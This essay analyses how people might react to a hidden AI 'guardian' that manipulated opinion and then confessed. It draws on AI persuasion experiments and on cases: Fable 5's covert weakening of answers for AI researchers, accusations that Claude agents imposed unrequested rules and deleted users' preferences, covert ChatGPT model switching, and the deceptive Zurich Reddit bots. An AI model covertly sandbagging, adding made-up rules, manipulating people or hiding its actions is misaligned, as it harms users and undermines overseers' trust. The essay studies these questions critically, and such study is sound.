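The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. No individual persuader clearly beat the AI. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

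The AI's main advantage was volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how persuasive it was than the number of accurate claims. Participants could barely tell when a persuader had made things up. A guardian could therefore persuade people with false claims about as easily as with true ones, and they would have trouble telling which it had used.

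In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with the unrelated chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by less than 7 pence.

These effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversations on policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. One conversation with an AI this persuasive would have little effect on how people felt about a guardian a year later.

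A guardian could talk to the same person many more times, though. If each conversation shifted someone's view by a lasting two points and the shifts added up, ten conversations would shift it by twenty. They might not add up, since later conversations could repeat earlier arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Their participants were also paid to talk to a stranger about policies like transport or policing, and nobody told them whether the stranger was a machine. People deciding whether to forgive the guardian would know who was talking to them and what it wanted.

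A larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, which had secret instructions to favor one side. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Some versions of the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, while others had only the secret goal and an instruction not to deceive.

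The table gives the results as odds ratios for the version with instructions to manipulate. A ratio of 2 means the odds of an outcome were twice as high after talking to the AI as after reading the cards, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Moved much further toward the side they already favored | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
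| Agreed to sign a petition or see an adviser | 1.34 | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Gave up or risked some of their own money | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |

Five of these twelve figures, including three of the four for health, are close enough to 1 that they could be due to chance. The model changed beliefs more easily than behavior, and results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. The choices had low stakes, and the funds and supplements were made up. But the comparison was demanding, because the cards were also written to persuade.

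The most relevant result for the guardian is that telling the model to manipulate people usually made little difference to its success, though it raised the share of policy replies with manipulative tactics from 9% to 30%. When given only the secret goal, the model still won over 46% of its opponents on public policy, compared with 31% for the cards. Appeals to fear or guilt tended to go with less success. A guardian that never lied or frightened anyone could therefore still shift opinion considerably by arguing for its side.

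### Why a managed reaction is hard to predict from history

In an unheated house, the weather outside is a good guide to the temperature in the living room. Once someone installs a heater with a thermostat, the weather matters much less, and the thermostat setting is the best guide. Someone who had studied only unheated houses would wrongly predict a cold living room in January.

Officials tried to influence how the public reacted to the exposed state programs, but they did it badly and late, so the reaction mostly reflected what people thought of the facts. A guardian that could shape the reaction would be partly choosing it. To predict how angry people would be, someone would need to know how angry the guardian wanted them to be, which can't be learned from the exposure of the Tuskegee study.

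How much this matters depends on how much control the guardian has. If *k* is the share of the reaction it controls, a rough forecast is

anger = *k* × (level the guardian aims for) + (1 − *k*) × (level history suggests)

Suppose the historical forecast is 8 and the guardian aims for 3. If the guardian controls a fifth of the reaction, the new forecast is 7, close to the historical one. If it controls nine-tenths, the new forecast is 3.5, and history barely affects it.

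Today's AI would be near the low end after one conversation and perhaps higher after a hundred. The guardian's control may also be incomplete, since it failed to stay hidden, but it may still be very good at explaining the secret afterward.

It also isn't obvious how strong a reaction a guardian would aim for. One that wanted to keep ruling would want calm, and might get it partly by encouraging people to rationalize. But a guardian that respected people might prefer them to be angry for a while if that was their honest reaction, and might even worry if they weren't.

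When state programs were exposed, a calm reaction usually meant that people didn't mind very much. If a guardian could manage opinion, calm would also be a reason to suspect that it had. Suppose the public would react calmly nine times in ten if the guardian managed opinion, and four times in ten if it left people alone. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should, on seeing calm, raise the probability of management from 50% to 69%.

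### Acceptance that power has produced

The same problem affects the question of whether the guardian is entitled to rule. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory," published after his death in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), that a state has to offer a justification of its power to each person it rules, because otherwise its rule is just the strong doing what they like to the weak. People's acceptance of the justification is normally evidence that it succeeds. But under what Williams called the critical theory principle, their acceptance doesn't count if it was produced by the power that needs justifying.

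Suppose a dictator runs all the schools and newspapers, and 90% of the country thinks he deserves to rule. By this principle, the 90% shows that his schools work but isn't evidence that he deserves to rule, because he would have got the same figure either way. He may still have the right to rule, but he can't use the public's approval to prove it.

A guardian that prepared the public for ten years and then won a referendum with 80% of the vote would be in the same position as the dictator. It would be legitimate in the descriptive sense, but the vote would not establish whether it was legitimate in the normative sense.

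Persuading someone with true statements is very different from threatening him, so a defender could object that Williams had coercion in mind and the guardian only talked to people. That objection is much weaker when the persuader also controls who else people hear from. The guardian had altered messages for fifteen years, so people who heard its arguments may not have heard the best replies to them. And if people can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, their agreement is weak evidence that the arguments were good.

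A more serious objection is that the principle seems to discredit every government. Democracies also teach children in state schools that democracy is a good system, so their citizens' approval is partly a product of the power it supports. To separate ordinary education from indoctrination, Williams suggested in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) asking whether people would keep a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. Most citizens who learn that their school taught them to value elections still value them, since they can find other reasons to do so and can hear from people who disagree.

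This test is harder for a prepared confession to pass than a plain one. Someone who accepts the guardian after a plain confession may already know everything that shaped her opinion, but someone who accepts it after ten years of preparation has not yet learned about the preparation, so nobody knows whether she would still accept it if she did. Some people would. If the guardian did stop two pandemics, they may decide they have good reason to be grateful, however they first came to feel that way.

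### Confessing without persuading

A guardian that understood this might confess what it had done, hand over its records and stay out of the argument that followed. If people then accepted it, they could say they had decided for themselves.

This plan is better than preparing the public, but the guardian can't fully carry it out, because whatever it confesses first will affect how people judge the rest. If it begins with the pandemics, people will weigh the man's death against the millions saved. If it begins with the dead man, the pandemics may sound like an excuse. Both versions are honest, but a superintelligence might foresee that 55% of people would accept it after the first and 40% after the second. It would then be choosing the result whichever version it used, even if it didn't want to, because it would know how people would react to each.

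People would also ask the guardian questions. If they asked about the election, it would have to either persuade them, in a sense, by answering or conceal more by refusing. Silence could sometimes be dangerous. If a frightened government were about to launch missiles at the data centers where it thought the guardian was running, a well-meaning guardian would presumably try to dissuade it.

The guardian could reduce its influence by giving some of these choices to people. A panel from several countries could write the announcement from the records, though the guardian would still decide which records to hand over. It could also answer only written questions, in public, with a limit on length and time for its critics to reply. The experiment that slowed the AI down suggests that such limits matter, because they removed its whole advantage over coached debaters. But the AI was still as persuasive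 as the best human persuaders in the study, and a superintelligence might do much better with fifty words than current systems do.

The harder problem is that people would have to take the guardian's restraint on trust. Someone who reads a forgiving editorial can't tell whether the guardian influenced it. Even if the guardian kept its word, people who knew what it could do would still suspect it whenever opinion moved in its favor. The guardian also can't undo the previous fifteen years, in which it affected what people read, who governed them and perhaps how they felt about machines.

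Restraint would still make the historical record more useful. A guardian that stays out of the argument reduces its share of the control, *k*, but not to zero. Suppose it could bring average anger anywhere between 2 and 9 using its full abilities, but only between 6 and 8 under strict limits. The state programs would be nearly worthless as a guide in the first case and fairly informative in the second.

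### A second exposure

A guardian that managed its own disclosure would create a new secret that could also be exposed. Suppose it prepares the public for ten years, then confesses, and the reaction is surprisingly mild. Five years later, a historian finds that it had paid for the most popular films about kind machines and had kept its sharpest critic from getting a university post.

One Cold War precedent is the CIA's secret funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an organization of anti-communist writers and artists, and through it the London magazine *Encounter*. When the funding became public in 1966 and 1967, two of the magazine's editors, Stephen Spender and Frank Kermode, resigned. Many of its contributors had believed what they wrote and would have written it for nothing, but they now had to wonder why the magazine had chosen them and whose articles it had turned down. The precedent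 is only partial, because the CIA was promoting a view of communism, not preparing people to forgive the CIA.

People who had forgiven the guardian would have the same doubts about themselves. A woman who had changed her mind after seeing one of the films would not know whether the forgiveness was her own or the guardian's doing. She might be angrier about this than she had been about the original secret, because the guardian had also interfered with how she judged what it had done. She would also be taking Bernard Williams's test in real life, since she would know how she had come to accept the guardian and could see whether she still did.

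Most of the excuses for the first secret would no longer apply. The guardian could argue that it had to hide to stop the launch, but stopping the launch didn't require hiding its films. It would also have deceived people while claiming to come clean. In the money game that Schweitzer and colleagues ran, a new promise did little to restore trust after earlier lies, and a guardian that had broken its promise of honesty would have to make another.

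How much of a gamble the preparation was depends on the chance of a second exposure. Suppose anger would peak at 6 after a plain confession, at 3 after a prepared one, and at 9 if the preparation came out. With a probability *r* that it does, the prepared route has the lower expected peak only if

3 × (1 − *r*) + 9 × *r* < 6

which is true when *r* is below 50%. If the chance of exposure is 5% a year, *r* passes 50% in the fourteenth year. A guardian planning to be around for a century should therefore prefer the plain confession, unless it is much better at hiding its persuasion than it was at hiding itself. It might be, since thousands of small nudges leave less to find than a halted laboratory or an altered launch order.

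The guardian could avoid a second exposure by confessing the preparation along with everything else. Lee's results suggest that this would make the confession less effective, because people would know how hard the guardian had worked to win them over. Confessing the preparation would leave less for a historian to find, but only if the list of films, leaks and ruined critics was complete, and only the guardian would know whether it was.

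## How people reacted when AI systems were found to have acted on them covertly

AI companies and researchers have already let AI systems act on people without telling them, though on a tiny scale compared with the guardian. Most of them said they were trying to protect somebody, and the secrets came out within months or even hours. The harm was much milder than in the state programs, so it is a little easier to see how people react to the concealment itself.

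### The safeguard on page 13

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a language model called Claude Fable 5, along with a 319-page system card describing its tests and safety measures. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help to people building the most advanced language models, and would not tell them. The disclosure drew an immediate outcry, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

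According to the passage quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard covered work such as designing AI chips and building the systems that train a model across many machines. When it detected such a request, it could change the prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction (steering), or slightly adjust the model's weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

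Fable 5 also had restrictions on cybersecurity, on biology and chemistry, and on attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Requests that triggered these restrictions went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user was told. The original card specified that AI researchers' requests would instead stay with Fable 5, which would give them a deliberately worse answer. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, and Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* both confused the two methods, reporting that Fable 5 had quietly sent the researchers' requests to a weaker model.

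Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but where few customers would look. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company's launch announcement listed only the three visible restrictions and promised to tell users whenever one took effect. Someone who read only the announcement would have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden restrictions.

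Anthropic gave a protective reason for restricting this work. In its revised *System Card* (2026), the company says it worries about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms. The restriction also served Anthropic's commercial interests, so outsiders could not easily tell how much of the motive was protective.

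Anthropic later explained, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that it hid the safeguard so it could release the model quickly while wrongly flagging very few requests. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. Part of this reasoning had already appeared as a guess in the LessWrong essay. Someone trying to trick a model can learn from each message saying a safeguard blocked the request, but learns much less from a slightly worse answer. Another question in the essay is why, if hiding works so well, Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, which seem more urgent.

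### The objections and the reversal

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. It came from open-source researchers already critical of Anthropic and from AI safety experts who usually sided with it. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called it appalling to lose access for his work "in an under the table fashion." Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

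Other critics were less concerned with the secrecy, and their objections would apply equally to an open restriction. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, complained that the policy would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

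Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune, and apologized. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like requests about biology or hacking. The company corrected the system card the next day and recorded the change in a changelog. But it kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it now also cited national security, saying it did not want to help foreign adversaries get more out of their AI chips.

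The quick reversal weakened the case for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said secrecy had made the release faster and the filter more precise, but these are reasons of convenience. The safeguard is therefore closer to the pointless secrecy that Myrick's respondents disliked most than to the guardian's altered launch order.

### Separating the secrecy from the restriction

Critics of Fable 5 could compare a hidden restriction with visible ones in the same product in the same week, a closer comparison than any of the state programs allowed.

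Lambert made this comparison in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters oversensitive and sometimes frustrating, but thought Anthropic was within its rights to use them and consistent in doing so. He called the hidden safeguard the damaging part. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, similarly thought in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to want others building frontier models with its product, even if some of those reasons were competitive, but he considered the original safeguard a serious mistake.

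The comparison is imperfect because the hidden safeguard also covered a different subject. It limited AI research, which many of the critics did for a living, while few of them worked on viruses. The LessWrong essay attributes the outrage both to Anthropic withholding help from AI researchers in particular and to its doing so silently, and suggests that either alone would probably have caused an uproar.

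The reversal allows a second comparison, between reactions before and after it. Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction but kept it, and it became broader in practice because the visible filter wrongly flagged more requests. If people had cared only about losing help, they should have become angrier. Mowshowitz considered the mistake fixed. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. This suggests that concealment accounted for a good part of the anger, but not all. However, Anthropic also apologized at the same time, which could have calmed people by itself.

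The secrecy also affected people whose requests the safeguard never touched. Suppose 5% of Fable 5's ordinary answers are bad, and so is every answer that the safeguard weakens. For a typical user, with 0.03% of requests affected, the chance that a bad answer came from the safeguard is about 0.6%. For a researcher whose work sets it off in 10% of requests, the chance is about 69%. A researcher who doesn't know how often her work sets off the safeguard can't tell how likely it is to have caused a bad answer. The LessWrong essay describes safety researchers who could not work out whether their projects fell under the policy and hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

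Users might not have noticed the weakening from the answers alone. A commenter on the essay describes checking the mathematics in a research paper after Anthropic had made the safeguard visible. The request went to Opus 4.8, whose work was so good that the commenter would not have known without the notice. People who learned about the guardian would have the same difficulty with much more at stake, since it could have caused any lost letter or failed experiment.

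### The accusations of November 2026

In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude models of sabotaging their work. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Pietro Schirano, who said the models tried to sabotage machine-learning research "at every stage" and that he had built a tool to send such work to competing models. Anthropic denies the accusation, and nobody has established that any sabotage took place.

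The most detailed complaint came from Jake Kozloski, the head of the matchmaking company Keeper. He said an audit by Google's Gemini 4 Neon model had found that Claude had added a rule to ignore members' stated preferences about skin tone and had deliberately damaged a model for estimating IQ. According to Mint's *Anthropic reacts as Claude accused of altering AI matchmaking startup's code*, he had published code and a test to support the skin tone claim, but not the logs behind the IQ claim.

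Freedom Bunker, a much less established outlet, gives a longer account of Kozloski's timeline. An engineer had asked Claude to test every preference about looks. One of Claude's helper agents labeled ethnicity a protected trait, another added skin tone, and a later agent deleted the preferences as if they were a bug. Kozloski said about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. A critic replied that Claude had told the engineer about the deletion and noted it in the summary that accompanied the code. Kozloski answered that no human had read every line and nobody had asked for the rule.

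Edwin Arbus, a spokesperson for Anthropic, wrote that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work." He attributed some of the reports to what the company calls overcaution, in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it has made for itself during long tasks. He said that users could ask Claude to review and remove those rules, and that Anthropic was working to reduce the problem.

Several of the accusations rest on weak evidence. Kozloski said he had told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, an instruction that makes a yes more likely. Suppose a model given that instruction reports sabotage 90% of the time when there is some and 60% of the time when there is none. Someone who had put the chance of sabotage at 10% should raise it only to about 14% after such a report. Other users confronted Claude and posted its admissions. El Observador's *Anthropic niega que Claude "sabotee"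 trabajos* cites Drew Breunig, a startup founder, who pointed out that asking a model proves nothing, because it will usually apologize after a disappointing session whether or not it did anything wrong.

One developer found that an image model built with Claude was still producing broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. Arbus replied that the comparison was unfair because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. The developer said he was collecting material to send to the company.

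Arbus also confirmed that Anthropic had limited some AI research skills in a later model, Fable 5.2, during training. He distinguished this from weakening answers at the time of a request, which he said the company did not do. A user who gets one bad answer can't tell which of the two caused it. The distinction still matters because limits set in training affect every user and outsiders can measure them, whereas the June safeguard singled out particular requests.

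Other causes of the November accusations are as plausible as the June episode. Neon was new and gave people a convenient second opinion, and each viral post led more developers to inspect their own code. The record does show that the June episode made Anthropic's denial less convincing to some people. People circulated screenshots of the original system card as if it were still in force, and the entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon asked for independent tests because the company had "done this in the past."

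A guardian that had stopped concealing anything would face the same problem. It would have to prove that the failures people now noticed were ordinary, and its earlier secrecy would make that harder to believe.

### Switching models for the user's own good

The Fable 5 safeguard worked against the users it was hidden from, supposedly to benefit everyone else. OpenAI said its covert switching in ChatGPT was for the users' own benefit.

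In late September 2025, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that OpenAI was testing a safety system. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, the system could pass a message to a model that OpenAI considered better at handling them. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

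OpenAI had strong reasons to act. A month earlier, the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide, had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. On September 2, OpenAI had announced that it would soon begin sending some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, whichever model the user picked. As with Fable 5, the company had published the general policy, but ChatGPT did not notify users when it applied to them.

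Many subscribers were angry anyway. They complained that they had paid for one model and received another, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. Their resentment resembles the reaction to paternalistic lies in the studies by Lupoli and colleagues, because OpenAI was guessing that sad or anxious people would be better off with a different model, and some of them strongly preferred the one they had chosen.

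The September complaints may have been largely about losing GPT-4o again, and the secrecy was probably not their main cause. OpenAI had removed the model openly in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and users protested so much that it restored the model for paying customers within days. OpenAI kept the switching, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that it would relax ChatGPT's restrictions for adults.

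### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The forum had nearly four million members and banned undisclosed AI comments. The accounts posed as people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another AI first guessed the reader's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts to help tailor the argument.

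The researchers said they wanted to learn how persuasive AI could be in a realistic setting, partly to help communities defend themselves against malicious use. They argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and said a person had checked every comment for harm before it was posted. After the experiment, they told the forum's moderators, who informed the members in late April 2025.

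The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. They pointed out that OpenAI had already studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything, which weakened the argument that the deception was necessary. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university warned the lead researcher and promised stricter ethical review. It initially defended publishing the results because of their importance, but the researchers apologized and decided not to publish.

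In the researchers' own early analysis, the AI's comments had changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did. This success won them little sympathy. A forum member had little reason to be glad that the deception had worked on him, since the benefit went to other people later. The guardian's persuasion would have the same problem, although people who had survived a pandemic would have received something in return.

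People were angry at the researchers for more than the concealment. Inventing a rape survivor to win an argument offended people in a way that an unlabeled but impersonal AI comment might not have. The researchers also knowingly broke a clear forum rule.

### Comparing the cases with the guardian

The table codes each case on the five differences between the guardian and the state programs. The November row describes the accusers' claims, which Anthropic denies.

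| | Meant well toward those it affected | Did what it set out to do | Protective record | Could be removed | Managed its disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 safeguard | Toward the public, by Anthropic's account | Unknown; hidden for about two days | None | Yes | Partly |
| November accusations | Disputed | Disputed | None | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT switching | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Unknown | None shown | Yes | Partly |
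| Zurich experiment | Toward society, by the researchers' account | Yes, by their early analysis | None | Yes | Partly |
| Guardian in the worked case | Toward most people | Yes | Three disasters, if people believe it | No | It could have |

Two columns are the same for every real case, as two were for the state programs. None of these systems had prevented a disaster, and someone could switch off each of them. The cases therefore provide no evidence about whether people would be grateful to a system that had protected them, or how they would react to living under one that nobody could remove.

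These cases are more useful on motive. People got angry in all three undisputed cases even though the operators claimed a protective purpose, so claiming one does not prevent anger. It may still have reduced the anger. Lambert and Mowshowitz both accepted some restrictions on safety or competitive grounds, and nobody compared Anthropic's product managers to the doctors at Tuskegee. But the harm was also far smaller, which could explain the milder reaction on its own.

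The cases also suggest that disclosure helps little if people don't notice it. Studies of stealing thunder found that confessing first usually earns some trust, but people reacted to Anthropic and OpenAI as if both companies had been caught. Critics of Fable 5 treated the paragraph on page 13 as something they had uncovered. If a guardian truthfully announced itself in an obscure document, people might still react as if somebody had exposed it.

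Disclosure also hurt Anthropic, which might have avoided the June outcry by leaving the paragraph out. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested that Anthropic kept it because some of its own researchers would have objected to the dishonesty of omitting it, and a leak would have done ten times as much damage to its reputation. If that estimate is right, disclosure was the better choice as long as the chance of a leak was above 10%. A company with many employees might reasonably fear that, but a guardian with none would be under much less pressure to admit anything.

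### Whom people blamed

In the three undisputed cases, people overwhelmingly blamed the makers and operators. Lambert and Howard criticized Anthropic, not Fable 5. The moderators complained to the University of Zurich about its researchers, and nobody asked to punish the language models that had written the comments. Subscribers who missed GPT-4o treated it more as something OpenAI had taken from them than as something to blame.

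The LessWrong essay compares Fable 5 to a scheming AI, one that seems helpful while secretly pursuing some other goal. But it says that nothing had gone wrong with the model, and blames Anthropic for making it act against its users. The essay therefore asks whether AI companies, as well as their models, are aligned with humanity, though it does not accuse Anthropic of being hostile to people.

Anthropic itself presents the model as something the safeguard might have harmed. It reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, though the launched version did not increase that distress. The model raised various concerns when the company interviewed it about the safeguards, and later preferred the visible version. It is uncertain whether such reports reflect any real experience, but they make it harder to see the model as the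 villain.

Blame was more divided in November. Kozloski described one Claude agent as imposing a rule, another as enforcing it and a third as misleading the company's leadership, much as someone might describe a group of disloyal employees. But he and the other accusers still made their demands of Anthropic, which could publish tests, retrain the model or compensate customers. If Arbus was right about overcaution, nobody at Anthropic had chosen the rule about skin tone, and the company was responsible for it mainly as a manufacturer is for a faulty product.

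When a person decided that an AI should act covertly, people blamed that person, but when the AI seemed to have made the decision itself, they also blamed the AI. The guardian would belong to the second group, where the only real case is the one whose facts are still disputed.

People might also look for a human to blame for the guardian. If a company had built it, the public could sue the company, question its engineers and perhaps punish executives who had known nothing about the election. This anger would be partly misdirected, since the engineers may have had no more control over the guardian than anyone else. If its makers were unknown or long dead, people would have only the guardian to blame, and none of these cases shows how they would react to that.

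The real cases also can't confirm Bigman and colleagues' finding that people feel less outrage toward algorithms than toward humans. Nobody can compare the reaction to the Zurich comments with the reaction to 1,700 equally deceptive comments that students had written themselves.

### Who complained, and what they could do about it

Most of the evidence comes from social media posts, many of them by AI researchers or developers, who understood what covertly weakening answers involved and had a professional interest in it. The outcry over Fable 5 was loud, but some prominent users did not join it. Goldman notes that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, focused on the model's performance rather than its restrictions. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards a little too sensitive.

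No published survey measured what the wider public thought of any of these cases. If 200 of a product's 100,000 users were angry and 150 of them posted about it, someone reading the posts would see almost nothing but anger, though only 0.2% of users were angry. Most of ChatGPT's users may never have heard of the switching. The guardian would have acted on everyone and everyone would hear about it, so the people reacting to it would be very different from those who read page 13 of a system card.

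Sales figures can't supply the missing evidence either. People who were angry at Anthropic could have cancelled their subscriptions, but on June 12, two days after the reversal, US export controls led the company to suspend Fable 5 for all users. The model became available again on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed* (2026), so during those weeks nobody could choose whether to keep using it.

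The operators were also unusually easy to pressure. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing shortly before the release, and it needed the goodwill of the researchers and developers who were complaining. It ended the secrecy almost immediately, which may have stopped the anger from growing. The University of Zurich had to protect its reputation and answer Reddit's lawyers. OpenAI conceded less, but it still had to explain itself within days.

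People who distrusted these systems could also stop using them. Schirano sent his research to other companies' models, and a forum member could close his account. Being able to leave may have kept some people calm, because they had less reason to fight. It may also have encouraged complaints, because a company that can lose customers has a reason to listen to them. People who discovered the guardian could not opt out of its influence on their elections, and these cases don't show whether that would make them angrier or just less likely to complain.
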